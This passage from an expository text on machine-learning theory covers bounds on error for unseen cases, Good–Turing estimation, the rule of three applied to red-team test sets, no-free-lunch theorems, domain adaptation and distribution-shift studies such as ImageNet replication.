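This average can understate the error on new cases, because it includes inputs from the training set, which a program can get right by memory. Suppose half the questions that reach a help desk repeat earlier ones word for word. A program that memorizes the old answers and gets every new question wrong has a generalization error of 50%. Its off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs not in the training set, is 100%.

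Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2005), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, a paper for the NeurIPS conference, showed how to limit the difference. Let $c$ be the coverage, meaning the probability that the next input already appears in the training set. Errors on new inputs are a subset of all errors, so

$$L_{\text{new}}(h) = \frac{\Pr(h \text{ is wrong and the input is new})}{\Pr(\text{the input is new})} \le \frac{L(h)}{1-c}.$$

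The same argument applied to correct answers gives a limit in the other direction, so $L_{\text{new}}(h)$ and $L(h)$ differ by at most $c$. At the help desk, $c$ is 0.5 and the difference is 50 percentage points, the most this bound allows.

Nobody knows $c$, but the number of repeats in the sample is a clue to it. A sample of $n$ cases contains at most $n$ different inputs, so it can't cover more probability than the $n$ most probable inputs do. If those inputs had a large share of the probability, many of the draws would fall among them and some would coincide, much as two people in a room of thirty often share a birthday. A sample with few repeats is therefore evidence that $c$ is small. In the simplest version of the result, a sample with $r$ repeats satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

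$$c \le 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta) + 2r\ln n}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 training photographs with no exact repeats, the coverage $c$ is at most 4.4%, at 95% confidence. If a separate test shows, also at 95% confidence, that the generalization error is at most 5.4%, then the error on photographs outside the training set is at most about 5.6%. This combined limit has 90% confidence because either of the two limits could fail. The limit on $c$ applies to every predictor, since coverage depends only on the data.

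Roos and colleagues also computed a sharper version for data sets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine.

| Data set | Cases | Repeats | Largest difference between the two errors (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 5,000 | 0 | 3.5 points |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0 | 3.8 points |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 9.6 points |
| Page Blocks | 5,473 | 80 | 35.1 points |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 65.0 points |

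The bound is weak when repeats are common, as they are in language. For such data, Roos and colleagues recommend an older method that uses the repeats.

### The total probability of kinds not yet observed

The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen. Suppose the biologists sort everything in their nets by hand, leaves and twigs included, and among 1,000 items they find 40 kinds that occur exactly once. The estimate is the number of such kinds divided by the number of observations, 40/1,000, or 4%. About 4% of further items from this stream should belong to kinds the biologists have not yet found.

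To see why this works, set aside one of the 1,000 items and look for its kind among the other 999. The search fails for exactly 40 of the items. So if the biologists had drawn any one of the items last, it would have been new to them in 40 cases out of 1,000. In symbols, if kind $j$ has probability $p_j$, the average values of the estimate and of the missing mass are

$$\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n}.$$

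The estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most $1/n$, which is 0.1 points here.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that a software user encounters a bug that testers missed. The bound holds only on average, so a developer can't rely on it as a ceiling for a single set of bug reports. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averages 29.3% and the true missing mass averages 27.7%, but the estimate is at least as high as the true value in only 53% of runs.

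A proper ceiling needs a margin. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives one that follows from work by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz: with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate is off by no more than

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points, so the biologists can conclude only that the missing mass is below about 20%. With 100,000 observations and 4,000 kinds that occur once, the estimate is again 4% but the margin is 1.6 points, which is still too wide to distinguish a missing mass of one in a thousand from one in a million. More data will not always help. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (2014) reports that no estimator is sure to become accurate relative to the missing mass unless something is known about the source.

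Missing mass can also be the error of a predictor. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies predictors that combine a general rule with memorized exceptions. For example, a program might form English plurals by a rule and keep a list of every exception in its training data. Its training error is zero, whatever its error on new text. It fails on a word exactly when the rule fails and the word was not in the training data, so its error is the missing mass among the words that break the rule. If 30 of the 1,000 training words break the rule and occur just once, the estimated error is 3%. Feldman and colleagues prove that such estimates are accurate for large samples if the rule comes from a class of low VC dimension or depends little on the particular sample. Without such a condition, the estimate can be very inaccurate,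 even when the rule's own training error is close to its generalization error.

For photographs, what matters is whether a new picture resembles an old one, not whether it repeats one exactly. Setting aside one item at a time still works. The analyst fixes a measure of similarity in advance and counts the photographs that resemble no other in the sample to estimate the chance that a new one will resemble none of them. Feldman and colleagues show that the mean squared error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, whatever the measure of similarity. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studies the chance that a new case falls near a value seen exactly $k$ times, and shows that the worst-case error is of the same order of magnitude as in the classical problem of exact matches.

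All of this depends on independent draws. In the reserve's bursts of 50 nearly identical frames, almost every photograph has 49 close matches, so the estimate would be near zero even if each burst showed something new. To avoid this, the staff would have to set aside whole bursts.

### What the 4% leaves open

The estimate doesn't identify the unseen kinds, and it requires someone who can recognize a new kind when they see it. If the vision system did the sorting, it would put every leaf into one of its 54 groups. Among 1,000 items, probably no group would occur exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. The estimate also depends on how finely people divide the kinds, since sorting beetles by species instead of by family usually leaves more kinds with a single specimen.

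The estimate also doesn't reflect harm. The unseen 4% might consist of harmless water beetles or include an invasive crayfish that will wipe out the stream's other animals, and the count of 40 would be the same. A related measure in *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) also covers conditions that have some examples but fewer than a set minimum, because a predictor may do badly on those too. It still measures how often such conditions occur, not how much harm each failure does.

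The estimate also applies only to the source that supplied the sample, and another source may have a quite different share of unlisted kinds. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that Böhme had earlier applied the same fraction to automatic testing tools, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs. There the fraction estimates the chance that the tool's next input triggers a new bug, which may have little to do with the bugs users will meet.

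Repairs can also change the source. Suppose 30% of testers hit a crash at sign-in. Once developers fix it, those testers reach screens they could not reach before, and the estimate did not include any bugs there. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore limit their claim to the software in its current state. In the cases that Chung and colleagues call malignant, the counts omit some people from the start because no data source reaches them.

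### When no test has failed

Testers often have a clean record and want to know how much it proves. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $(1-p)^n$ is at most $e^{-pn}$, and $e^{-3}$ is just under 0.05. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the exact formula, which puts the failure rate below 10% after 29 clean trials, below 1% after 299, and below 0.1% after 2,995. After 1,000 clean trials, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.3%, much tighter than the 3.9% from the one-sided Hoeffding inequality.

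Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask a language model for harmful material. If a model gives no harmful answers, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. Kaur also calculates how much this clean record should shift beliefs about the harm rate. A clean record is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it distinguishes those rates well. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so claims about rare harms need far more testing.

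The trials must also be independent and resemble actual use. If the 520 prompts were rewordings of 20 requests, and the model treated all versions of a request alike, there would be only 20 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 14%.

The same reasoning can cover many kinds of event at once. If one kind of animal is absent from 1,000 independent nets, the 95% upper limit on its chance of appearing in a net is 0.3%. For a list of $M$ possible kinds and $n$ nets, dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the kinds gives an upper limit of $\ln(M/0.05)/n$ for the most common absent kind. With 10,000 possible kinds and 1,000 nets, that is 1.2%. This limit supplements the Good–Turing estimate, which can't distinguish thousands of very rare kinds from one that is fairly common, but it requires a number for $M$. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application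 to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the number of kinds is unbounded, no useful upper limit chosen before seeing the data is valid for every source. The paper instead constructs upper limits that depend on the data, under a mild condition on how common the kinds are in total.

### Averages that hide a rare group

A system that fails on every member of a group making up 0.2% of cases still has a 13.5% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. Measured error rates can hide such groups too. If a group has share $s$ of the cases and the predictor's error within it is $L_g(h)$, the group contributes $s\,L_g(h)$ to the overall error, so

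$$L_g(h) \le \frac{L(h)}{s}.$$

Here is what this allows when the overall error is 1%, and the margin the staff would get from only the group's photographs in a random test set of 10,000.

| Group's share of cases | Highest possible error in the group | Group's photographs in the test set | 95% margin for the group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5% | 20% | 500 | 6.1 points |
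| 1% | 100% | 100 | 13.6 points |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10 | 42.9 points |

Suppose boar appear in 0.5% of the reserve's photographs and the program labels them all "deer". This adds only 0.5 percentage points to its generalization error, so the program can be 99% accurate overall and still be useless for warning visitors about boar. The staff can discover the problem by collecting more boar photographs, and with 10,000 of them the margin for boar is back to 1.4 points. But they can only do this for groups they think to check, and they may not think to check boar photographed from behind at dusk.

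### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everything so far concerns how well a given predictor does on unseen cases, but the no-free-lunch theorems concern whether a learner can find a good predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that follows from counting. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of $k$ outputs to each of $N$ inputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for $m$ of them. Each of the other $N-m$ inputs could have any output, so $k^{N-m}$ functions fit the observations. For any unseen input, $k^{N-m-1}$ of these functions give each possible output, so whatever the learner predicts there is right for one in $k$ of the functions that fit.

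Take their example in arithmetic modulo 19 again, where the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. With inputs and outputs from 0 to 18, about 288 quintillion functions fit, and for the input 0, each of the 19 possible outputs has about 15 quintillion of them in its favor. Two of the functions are

$$f_1(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9 \pmod{19}.$$

The function $f_1$ maps 0 to 0, while $f_2$ maps it to 9. Most people would bet on $f_1$, but class size alone doesn't justify that choice. Learning theory gives tighter bounds for smaller classes, and there are only 361 straight lines, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three. However, $f_2$ also belongs to a class of 361, the cubics that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$.

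The finite-class bound requires a class fixed in advance, but Ebtekar and colleagues built the cubic class around the data, which they concede feels like cheating. Still, a learner who had happened to fix that class beforehand would have the same guarantee as one who had fixed the class of lines.

The two learners would perform very differently. Subtracting $f_1$ from any member of the cubic class leaves a cubic, which is zero for at most three inputs. So if $f_1$ is the true function and all inputs are equally likely, every member of the cubic class is wrong at least 84% of the time. If $f_2$ is the true function, every straight line is wrong at least that often.

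A learner overfits when its error is much higher on new cases than on the training data, and underfits when its error on the training data is already high. A small class of functions protects against overfitting but may contain none that fits the data. The class of all functions always contains one that fits, but the learner has no reason to choose it over the quintillions of others that fit equally well. The Occam's razor bound is a compromise, but its guarantee is tight only if the functions with large shares of the error budget suit the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that theory can rule out overfitting or underfitting, but not both, unless the learner starts with a suitable inductive bias.

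They show that other measures of complexity don't supply the bias either. Take all linear classifiers that answer "animal" or "empty", and reverse their answers on every photograph whose pixel values add up to an odd number. The resulting rules are absurd, but the class has the same VC dimension and therefore the same bound. The counting argument also applies to past experience, because each earlier problem is just one observation in the larger problem of guessing what the next one will be like. They propose starting with a preference for short computer programs.

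Even under the theorem, a good score on enough independent held-out cases is evidence that a predictor fixed beforehand has a low generalization error, whatever the true function is. But the counting argument implies that for most functions, a learner will rarely have a low-error predictor to test. Guessing until a predictor passes doesn't solve this problem. A random guess gets all five new inputs right about once in 2.5 million tries, and with that many candidates, the union bound's margin for a five-case test is over 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing even for a perfect score.

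### Which guarantees survive

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the original no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, and Wolpert drew the stronger conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with someone who guesses on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. Of the eight possible histories, any method of guessing is always right in one, wrong once in three others, wrong twice in another three, and always wrong in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error of one half.

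Wolpert argues that even cross-validation has no special justification. Cross-validation chooses among algorithms by their errors on held-out data, but under the theorems it performs the same on average on unseen cases as a procedure that chooses the algorithm with the most errors. Wolpert defends the theorems again in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), using the example of two scientists with different learning procedures. He concludes that there is no a priori reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

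Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the averaging. Treating all histories as equally likely assumes that past mornings, however many there have been, have no bearing on the next one. In such a world nobody can learn anything, so all methods tie, and Wolpert gives no good reason to think the actual world is like that. Without the averaging, a weaker statement still holds. Every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

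They add that many standard methods take a second input, the hypothesis class, and that it is fair to judge such a method by how well it does with the class it receives. Empirical risk minimization passes this test. For a class of $M$ predictors and a sample of $n$ cases, its expected error exceeds that of the best predictor in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{2n}},$$

which is 2.6 points for a million predictors and 10,000 cases. A perverse method that picks the predictor with the most training errors ends up, by the same mathematics, within 2.6 points of the worst. Both results hold for every distribution $p$, so the theorem can't overturn them.

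This looks like a contradiction, since the original theorem gives both methods an average error of 50% on unseen inputs. Wolpert's explanation was that the theorem excludes training inputs while learning theory includes them. But Roos and colleagues had shown that this often makes a negligible difference. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million examples, the two error rates differ on average by less than one in a million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the apparent contradiction differently. If one method's error is within 2.6 points of the best predictor's in the class, the other's is within 2.6 points of the worst's, and both average 50%, then the best predictor averages at least 47.4% and the worst at most 52.6%. Under Wolpert's assumption, then, even the best predictor in the class does little better than guessing on average.

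Both sides accept that data alone can't supply the inductive bias, but they disagree about whether that is a defect in the theory. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think a guarantee relative to the chosen class is all that anyone can ask of a general method. In their view, the reasons for choosing the class come from the case at hand, such as what the reserve's staff know about how boar look. Sterkenburg (2023) likewise defends Occam's razor as a rule justified relative to a model. Ebtekar and colleagues want to explain general-purpose AI models, which people use for tasks that nobody had in mind when choosing the class.

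Ebtekar and colleagues have the better argument about large neural networks. A large network can represent almost any function, so its hypothesis class introduces hardly any bias, and most of the bias must come from the training procedure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that method and model are hard to separate in such networks. They also acknowledge that the advantage of empirical risk minimization over its opposite, choosing the predictor with the most training errors, depends on the i.i.d. assumption. If future cases come from a different source, the predictor with the fewest training errors may be the worst one.

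## What happens to error when inputs come from a different source?

Suppose one source produces only odd hundredths between 0 and 1 (0.01, 0.03 and so on), for which the right answer is always "no", and another produces only even hundredths, for which it is always "yes". A predictor that always answers "no" has zero error on the first source and 100% error on the second.

This construction comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010). The two sources have the same average and nearly the same range, and no amount of data from the odd source would reveal the problem. A theorem that covered every pair of sources would have to cover this one, so a useful guarantee needs an assumption about how the two sources are related.

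### A bound for a second source

Let $p$ be the distribution that supplied the training data and $q$ the one that the predictor meets in use. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every predictor $h$ in the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$L_q(h) \le L_p(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(p,q) + \lambda,$$

where

$$d(p,q) = 2\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_p(h\ne h') - \Pr_q(h\ne h')\right| \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left[L_p(h') + L_q(h')\right].$$

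The divergence $d(p,q)$ measures how much the rate of disagreement between two predictors in the class can change from one source to the other. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single predictor in the class achieves on the two sources.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint hypothesis, $h^*$. Whenever $h$ errs on a case from $q$, either $h^*$ errs too or the two disagree, so $L_q(h)$ is at most $L_q(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement under $q$. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement under $p$ by at most half the divergence. Under $p$, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs, which happens at a rate of at most $L_p(h) + L_p(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

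Suppose the reserve's program learned from summer photographs and errs on 4% of them. Suppose also that the rate at which any two programs in the class disagree changes by at most 6 points between summer and winter, and that some program in the class errs on 1% of summer photographs and 3% of winter ones. Then the reserve's program has a winter error of at most $4 + 6 + (1 + 3) = 14\%$.

The staff can estimate the 4% from labelled summer photographs. They can estimate the divergence without winter labels by searching for a rule that separates summer photographs from winter ones. Each rule must have the form "these two programs disagree about this photograph", and the better such a rule separates the two sets, the larger the divergence. This method compares whole collections, so it doesn't solve the separate problem of recognizing a single unfamiliar photograph.

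Estimating the divergence, though, takes a lot of data and computation. For linear classifiers on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, reducing the theorem's margin for the divergence to 10 points takes about 195 million unlabelled images from each source. Finding the linear classifier that best separates the sources is also computationally intractable. In their experiments, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier to separate the sources. This can only understate the divergence, so the result may be too low to give a valid bound.

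Those experiments used the words of Amazon reviews to predict whether the customer liked the product, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as sources. The more distant sources led to higher error on clothing reviews, so the divergence was a useful guide for choosing a source. It was much less useful as a guarantee, because for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above one half, which put the bound above the error rate of random guessing.

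Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without labels from the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of these labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from another source. In a calculation with values close to those in their experiment, about 3,130 labelled target reviews are enough to make source reviews useless, however many there are. Ben-David and colleagues assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible for reviews, because a classifier that gives weight to positive and negative words should work for any product. The bound therefore depends on a judgment about language, though a sensible one.

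The error caused by leaves in the biologists' nets is part of $\lambda$. If 10% of the photographs from a new stream show leaves, $\lambda$ is at least 10 points, because none of the 54 labels fits a leaf. Comparing unlabelled photographs might reveal that the new ones look different, but it would not reveal that all 54 labels are wrong for the leaves.

### Why the assumptions can't be dropped

Many methods for learning across sources assume covariate shift, in which each input keeps its correct answer. This assumption can't replace the others, as the example of the odd and even hundredths shows. Each number there has only one answer, so covariate shift holds. The divergence is also small if the class consists of cut-off rules, which answer "yes" below some number and "no" above it. Two cut-off rules disagree on an interval, and every interval contains about equal shares of the two sources.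 But for every cut-off rule, the errors on the two sources add up to nearly 100%, so $\lambda$ is close to 1.

Even a cleverer learner that also studied unlabelled cases from the target would do no better. In two possible worlds, the odd hundredths all have the answer "no", but the even hundredths are all "yes" in one world and all "no" in the other. The learner receives labelled odd hundredths and unlabelled even ones. This data is the same in both worlds, so the learner can't tell them apart. Whatever predictor it returns, the errors on the even hundredths in the two worlds add up to 100%, so the error is at least 50% in one of them.

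Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that no learner is guaranteed to succeed given only covariate shift and a small divergence, or only covariate shift and a small $\lambda$. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are enough, even for a learner that just minimizes its training error, so the covariate shift assumption is then unnecessary.

Learning across sources often works because similar inputs, such as similar photographs, usually have the same label. If labels rarely change from one hundredth to the next, a learner can use labelled odd-numbered hundredths to predict many of the even-numbered ones. But relying on this similarity replaces one assumption with another, and even strong assumptions may not be enough. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* assumes covariate shift, a very strong relationship between the sources, and a small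 known class that contains a perfect predictor for the target. Even under these assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit.

### Reweighting the training data

If the target contains the same kinds of cases as the training source in different proportions, the analyst can correct for the difference. The method is called importance weighting. Write $e_h(x)$ for the probability that $h$ errs on input $x$, which is the same for both sources under covariate shift. Multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ gives

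$$L_q(h) = \sum_x q(x)\,e_h(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,e_h(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the training source in which each case counts $q(x)/p(x)$ times.

Suppose 10% of the reserve's labelled photographs were taken at night, and the program errs on 2% of daytime photographs and 12% of night ones, so its overall error is 3%. In winter, half the photographs will be taken at night. To estimate the winter error from the same sample, we give each night photograph a weight of 5 (50%/10%) and each daytime one a weight of 5/9 (50%/90%). The weighted error is 7%, which is correct for winter if night photographs in winter resemble those in the sample.

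Importance weighting widens the margin. With weights of up to 5, a single weighted loss can be as large as 5, so the simple Hoeffding margin for 10,000 photographs grows from 1.4 points to 6.8. If only 0.1% of the labelled photographs were taken at night, the weight would be 500, the estimate would depend mainly on ten photographs, and the margin would be over 600 points. With no night photographs, the weight is undefined because computing it would mean dividing by zero. Importance weighting therefore requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case $q$ can produce must have some probability under $p$.

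*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that overlap typically fails in the high-dimensional problems of modern machine learning. A popular alternative is to train a network to describe photographs so that the two sources look alike. This lowers the divergence but can raise $\lambda$. In the extreme case, a network that describes every photograph identically reduces the divergence to zero, but no classifier can use those descriptions to tell a deer from a boar.

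Weighting can also do harm when it seems justified. In another example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With their adjustable parameter set to 0.1, the right answer is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from there to 0.9, and "yes" again above 0.9. The best cut-off rule switches from "yes" to "no" at 0.7 and has an error of 10%. If the rule is then used only on inputs above 0.9, it is always wrong. Weighting makes the learner use only the training cases above 0.9, which moves the cut-off to 1 and reduces the error to zero.

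If the answers above 0.9 are instead all "no" in use, the unweighted rule is always right and the weighted rule is always wrong. This is consistent with covariate shift if, as before, the labelled cases fall on odd points and the cases in use fall on even ones. The learner's data are the same in both scenarios, so they can't show whether weighting will help.

### Choosing which shifts to allow

The staff may not know how many winter photographs will come from the night, but they may be able to give a range. Distributionally robust optimization picks the predictor whose error is lowest in the worst case over a set $\mathcal{C}$ of distributions:

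$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\;\max_{q\in\mathcal{C}}\;L_q(h).$$

This resembles the safety margin that Varshney and Alemzadeh proposed, except that the uncertain quantity is now the distribution. We can compare the program above with a second one that errs on 4% of daytime photographs and 6% of nighttime ones.

| Share of photographs from the night | Error of the original program | Error of the second program |
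|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in training | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 11.0% | 5.8% |

Minimizing error on the training mixture selects the original program. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains every mixture with a night share from 10% to 50%, the robust choice is the second program, whose error is at most 5.0% across that range. The staff have turned an unknown unknown into a known unknown, because the night share is now a listed quantity with a range. If the night share reaches 90%, which is outside the range, the second program's error is 5.8%, above the 5.0% bound.

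Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, describe a trade-off in choosing the size of the set of distributions. A set that is too small may leave out the true distribution, in which case the worst-case error no longer bounds the actual error. A set that is too large makes the bound loose and the predictor overly conservative. They place Bayesian methods in the same framework, since these average over a set of distributions instead of taking the worst case, though that set must also contain the true distribution.

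None of these mixtures contains a lynx. Whether the staff could choose a set broad enough to include animals nobody has thought of depends on how they measure the distance between distributions. They could allow every $q$ whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, is below some limit. That divergence is infinite if $q$ gives any weight to a kind of case that $p$ never produces, so every such set excludes new kinds, whatever the limit.

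Another option is to allow every $q$ that changes the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points. This set does include sources in which up to 5% of photographs show something new, and the error under every source in the set is at most $L_p(h)$ plus 5 percentage points. But the 5% is a guess, like the biologists' figure for the share of leaves, and if new animals make up 20% of the photographs, the set doesn't contain the true source. Allowing these sources also leaves the loss table unchanged.

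### Collecting ImageNet a second time

These results describe the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much error rises in a mild case. They tried to copy the test sets of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, during a similar period, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to check the labels using the original instructions. They then tested about a decade's worth of classifiers on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

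Every classifier was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, although the confidence interval from the original test was less than one point wide.

Write $S$ for the old test set, $S'$ for the new one, and $p$ and $q$ for their sources. The increase in measured error then has three parts:

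$$\hat{L}(h,S') - \hat{L}(h,S) = \underbrace{L_p(h) - \hat{L}(h,S)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{L_q(h) - L_p(h)}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{\hat{L}(h,S') - L_q(h)}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

Sampling error is about one point for 10,000 images, far too little to explain the drop in accuracy on the new test images. The newest classifiers lost the least accuracy. They should have lost the most if the drop came from adaptivity, the commonly suspected cause, since researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same test images for years. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images came from a slightly harder distribution, despite their care in collecting them.

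A year later, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained much of this drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the two ImageNet test sets using each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that it shows the object on its label. Because only a few workers rated each image, the estimates were noisy and some images scored well by luck. Selecting images by score let in more of these from the new pool than from the old one, so the new images were less clear than their scores suggested. After measuring the frequencies again and correcting for the noise, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop.

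This correction explains most of the drop, but the classifiers still make the extra mistakes. The team tried to avoid any difference in how people chose the images, yet one too subtle for them to notice lowered accuracy by about 8 points. The margin of sampling error on the original test could not have included that drop.

### When accuracy on one source predicts accuracy on another

The drop was surprisingly regular, and Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked whether it is as regular under larger shifts. They trained thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on held-out cases from its training source against its accuracy on cases from a second source. They scaled both axes with the probit function, which converts an accuracy into the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean,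 that has that share of the area below it. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2.

On many pairs of sources, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Training source | Second source | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
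| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the re-collection by Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

Training a model longer, or on more data from the same source, only moved it along the line. The divergence bound can show that two accuracies are close, but it doesn't predict this pattern, in which they are far apart and yet one almost determines the other.

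Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and inputs with $k$ coordinates that follow a bell curve around $\mu$ or $-\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier gives each input a score $\theta\cdot x$, with $\theta$ of length 1, and answers with the sign of the score. Its accuracy on the probit scale is $\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma$, the number of standard deviations between the average score and zero. Now let the shift multiply the signal $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiply the noise $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and add to the signal a push of size $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new accuracy, on the same scale, is

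$$\frac{\theta\cdot(\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta)}{\gamma\sigma} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is close to zero, typically around $1/\sqrt{k}$. Dropping that term leaves a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, which is the same for every classifier. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy on the old source gets 75.8% on the new one, and one with 97.7% gets 91.9%.

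The line would fail if the derivation's assumptions did not hold. One assumption is that the shift is unrelated to how the classifiers differ. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose $\Delta$ to hurt some of them much more than others. Pretraining on other data can also give a classifier information about $\Delta$, which may be why pretrained wildlife models follow a different line. The derivation also assumes that the noise keeps its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was 0.44 when the noise was equal in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of correlations as the images.

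Accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on data from a new source well when the labels keep their meaning and the shift makes the task harder for all models in much the same way. It is particularly good for ranking models. Someone choosing between two ImageNet classifiers in 2019 would almost always have been right to take the one with the higher score on the original test.

That still isn't a guarantee. Miller and colleagues drew each line after testing many models on labelled cases from the second source. A high $R^2$ means the line fits other models tested on that source, but it doesn't give the slope for a third source. The reserve's staff have one program and no labels from next winter, so they can't know which line their program will be on, or whether there will be a line.

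*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) partly fills this gap by comparing pairs of neural networks. When the networks' accuracies on the two sources fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks give the same answer tend to fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an analyst can find the line from unlabelled cases and use it to predict accuracy on the new source. But this remains an observed regularity, and it could mislead if the networks shared a mistake, because two networks that both label a leaf as a stonefly still count as agreeing.

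### Equal test scores and different behaviour

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' results is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of breast-cancer tissue. The task is to decide whether an image contains tumour. The models learned from some hospitals' images and were then tested on images from a new hospital, which had its own way of staining and imaging slides. Among models that were right on about 95% of held-out images from the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital's images ranged from about 50%, no better than a coin toss for a yes-or-no question, to about 95%.

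Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in 2020. Many predictors can fit the training data and get the same test score, yet behave differently on data from elsewhere. Incidental choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which one a developer gets. A bound on generalization error would be the same for two tissue classifiers that differ in this way.

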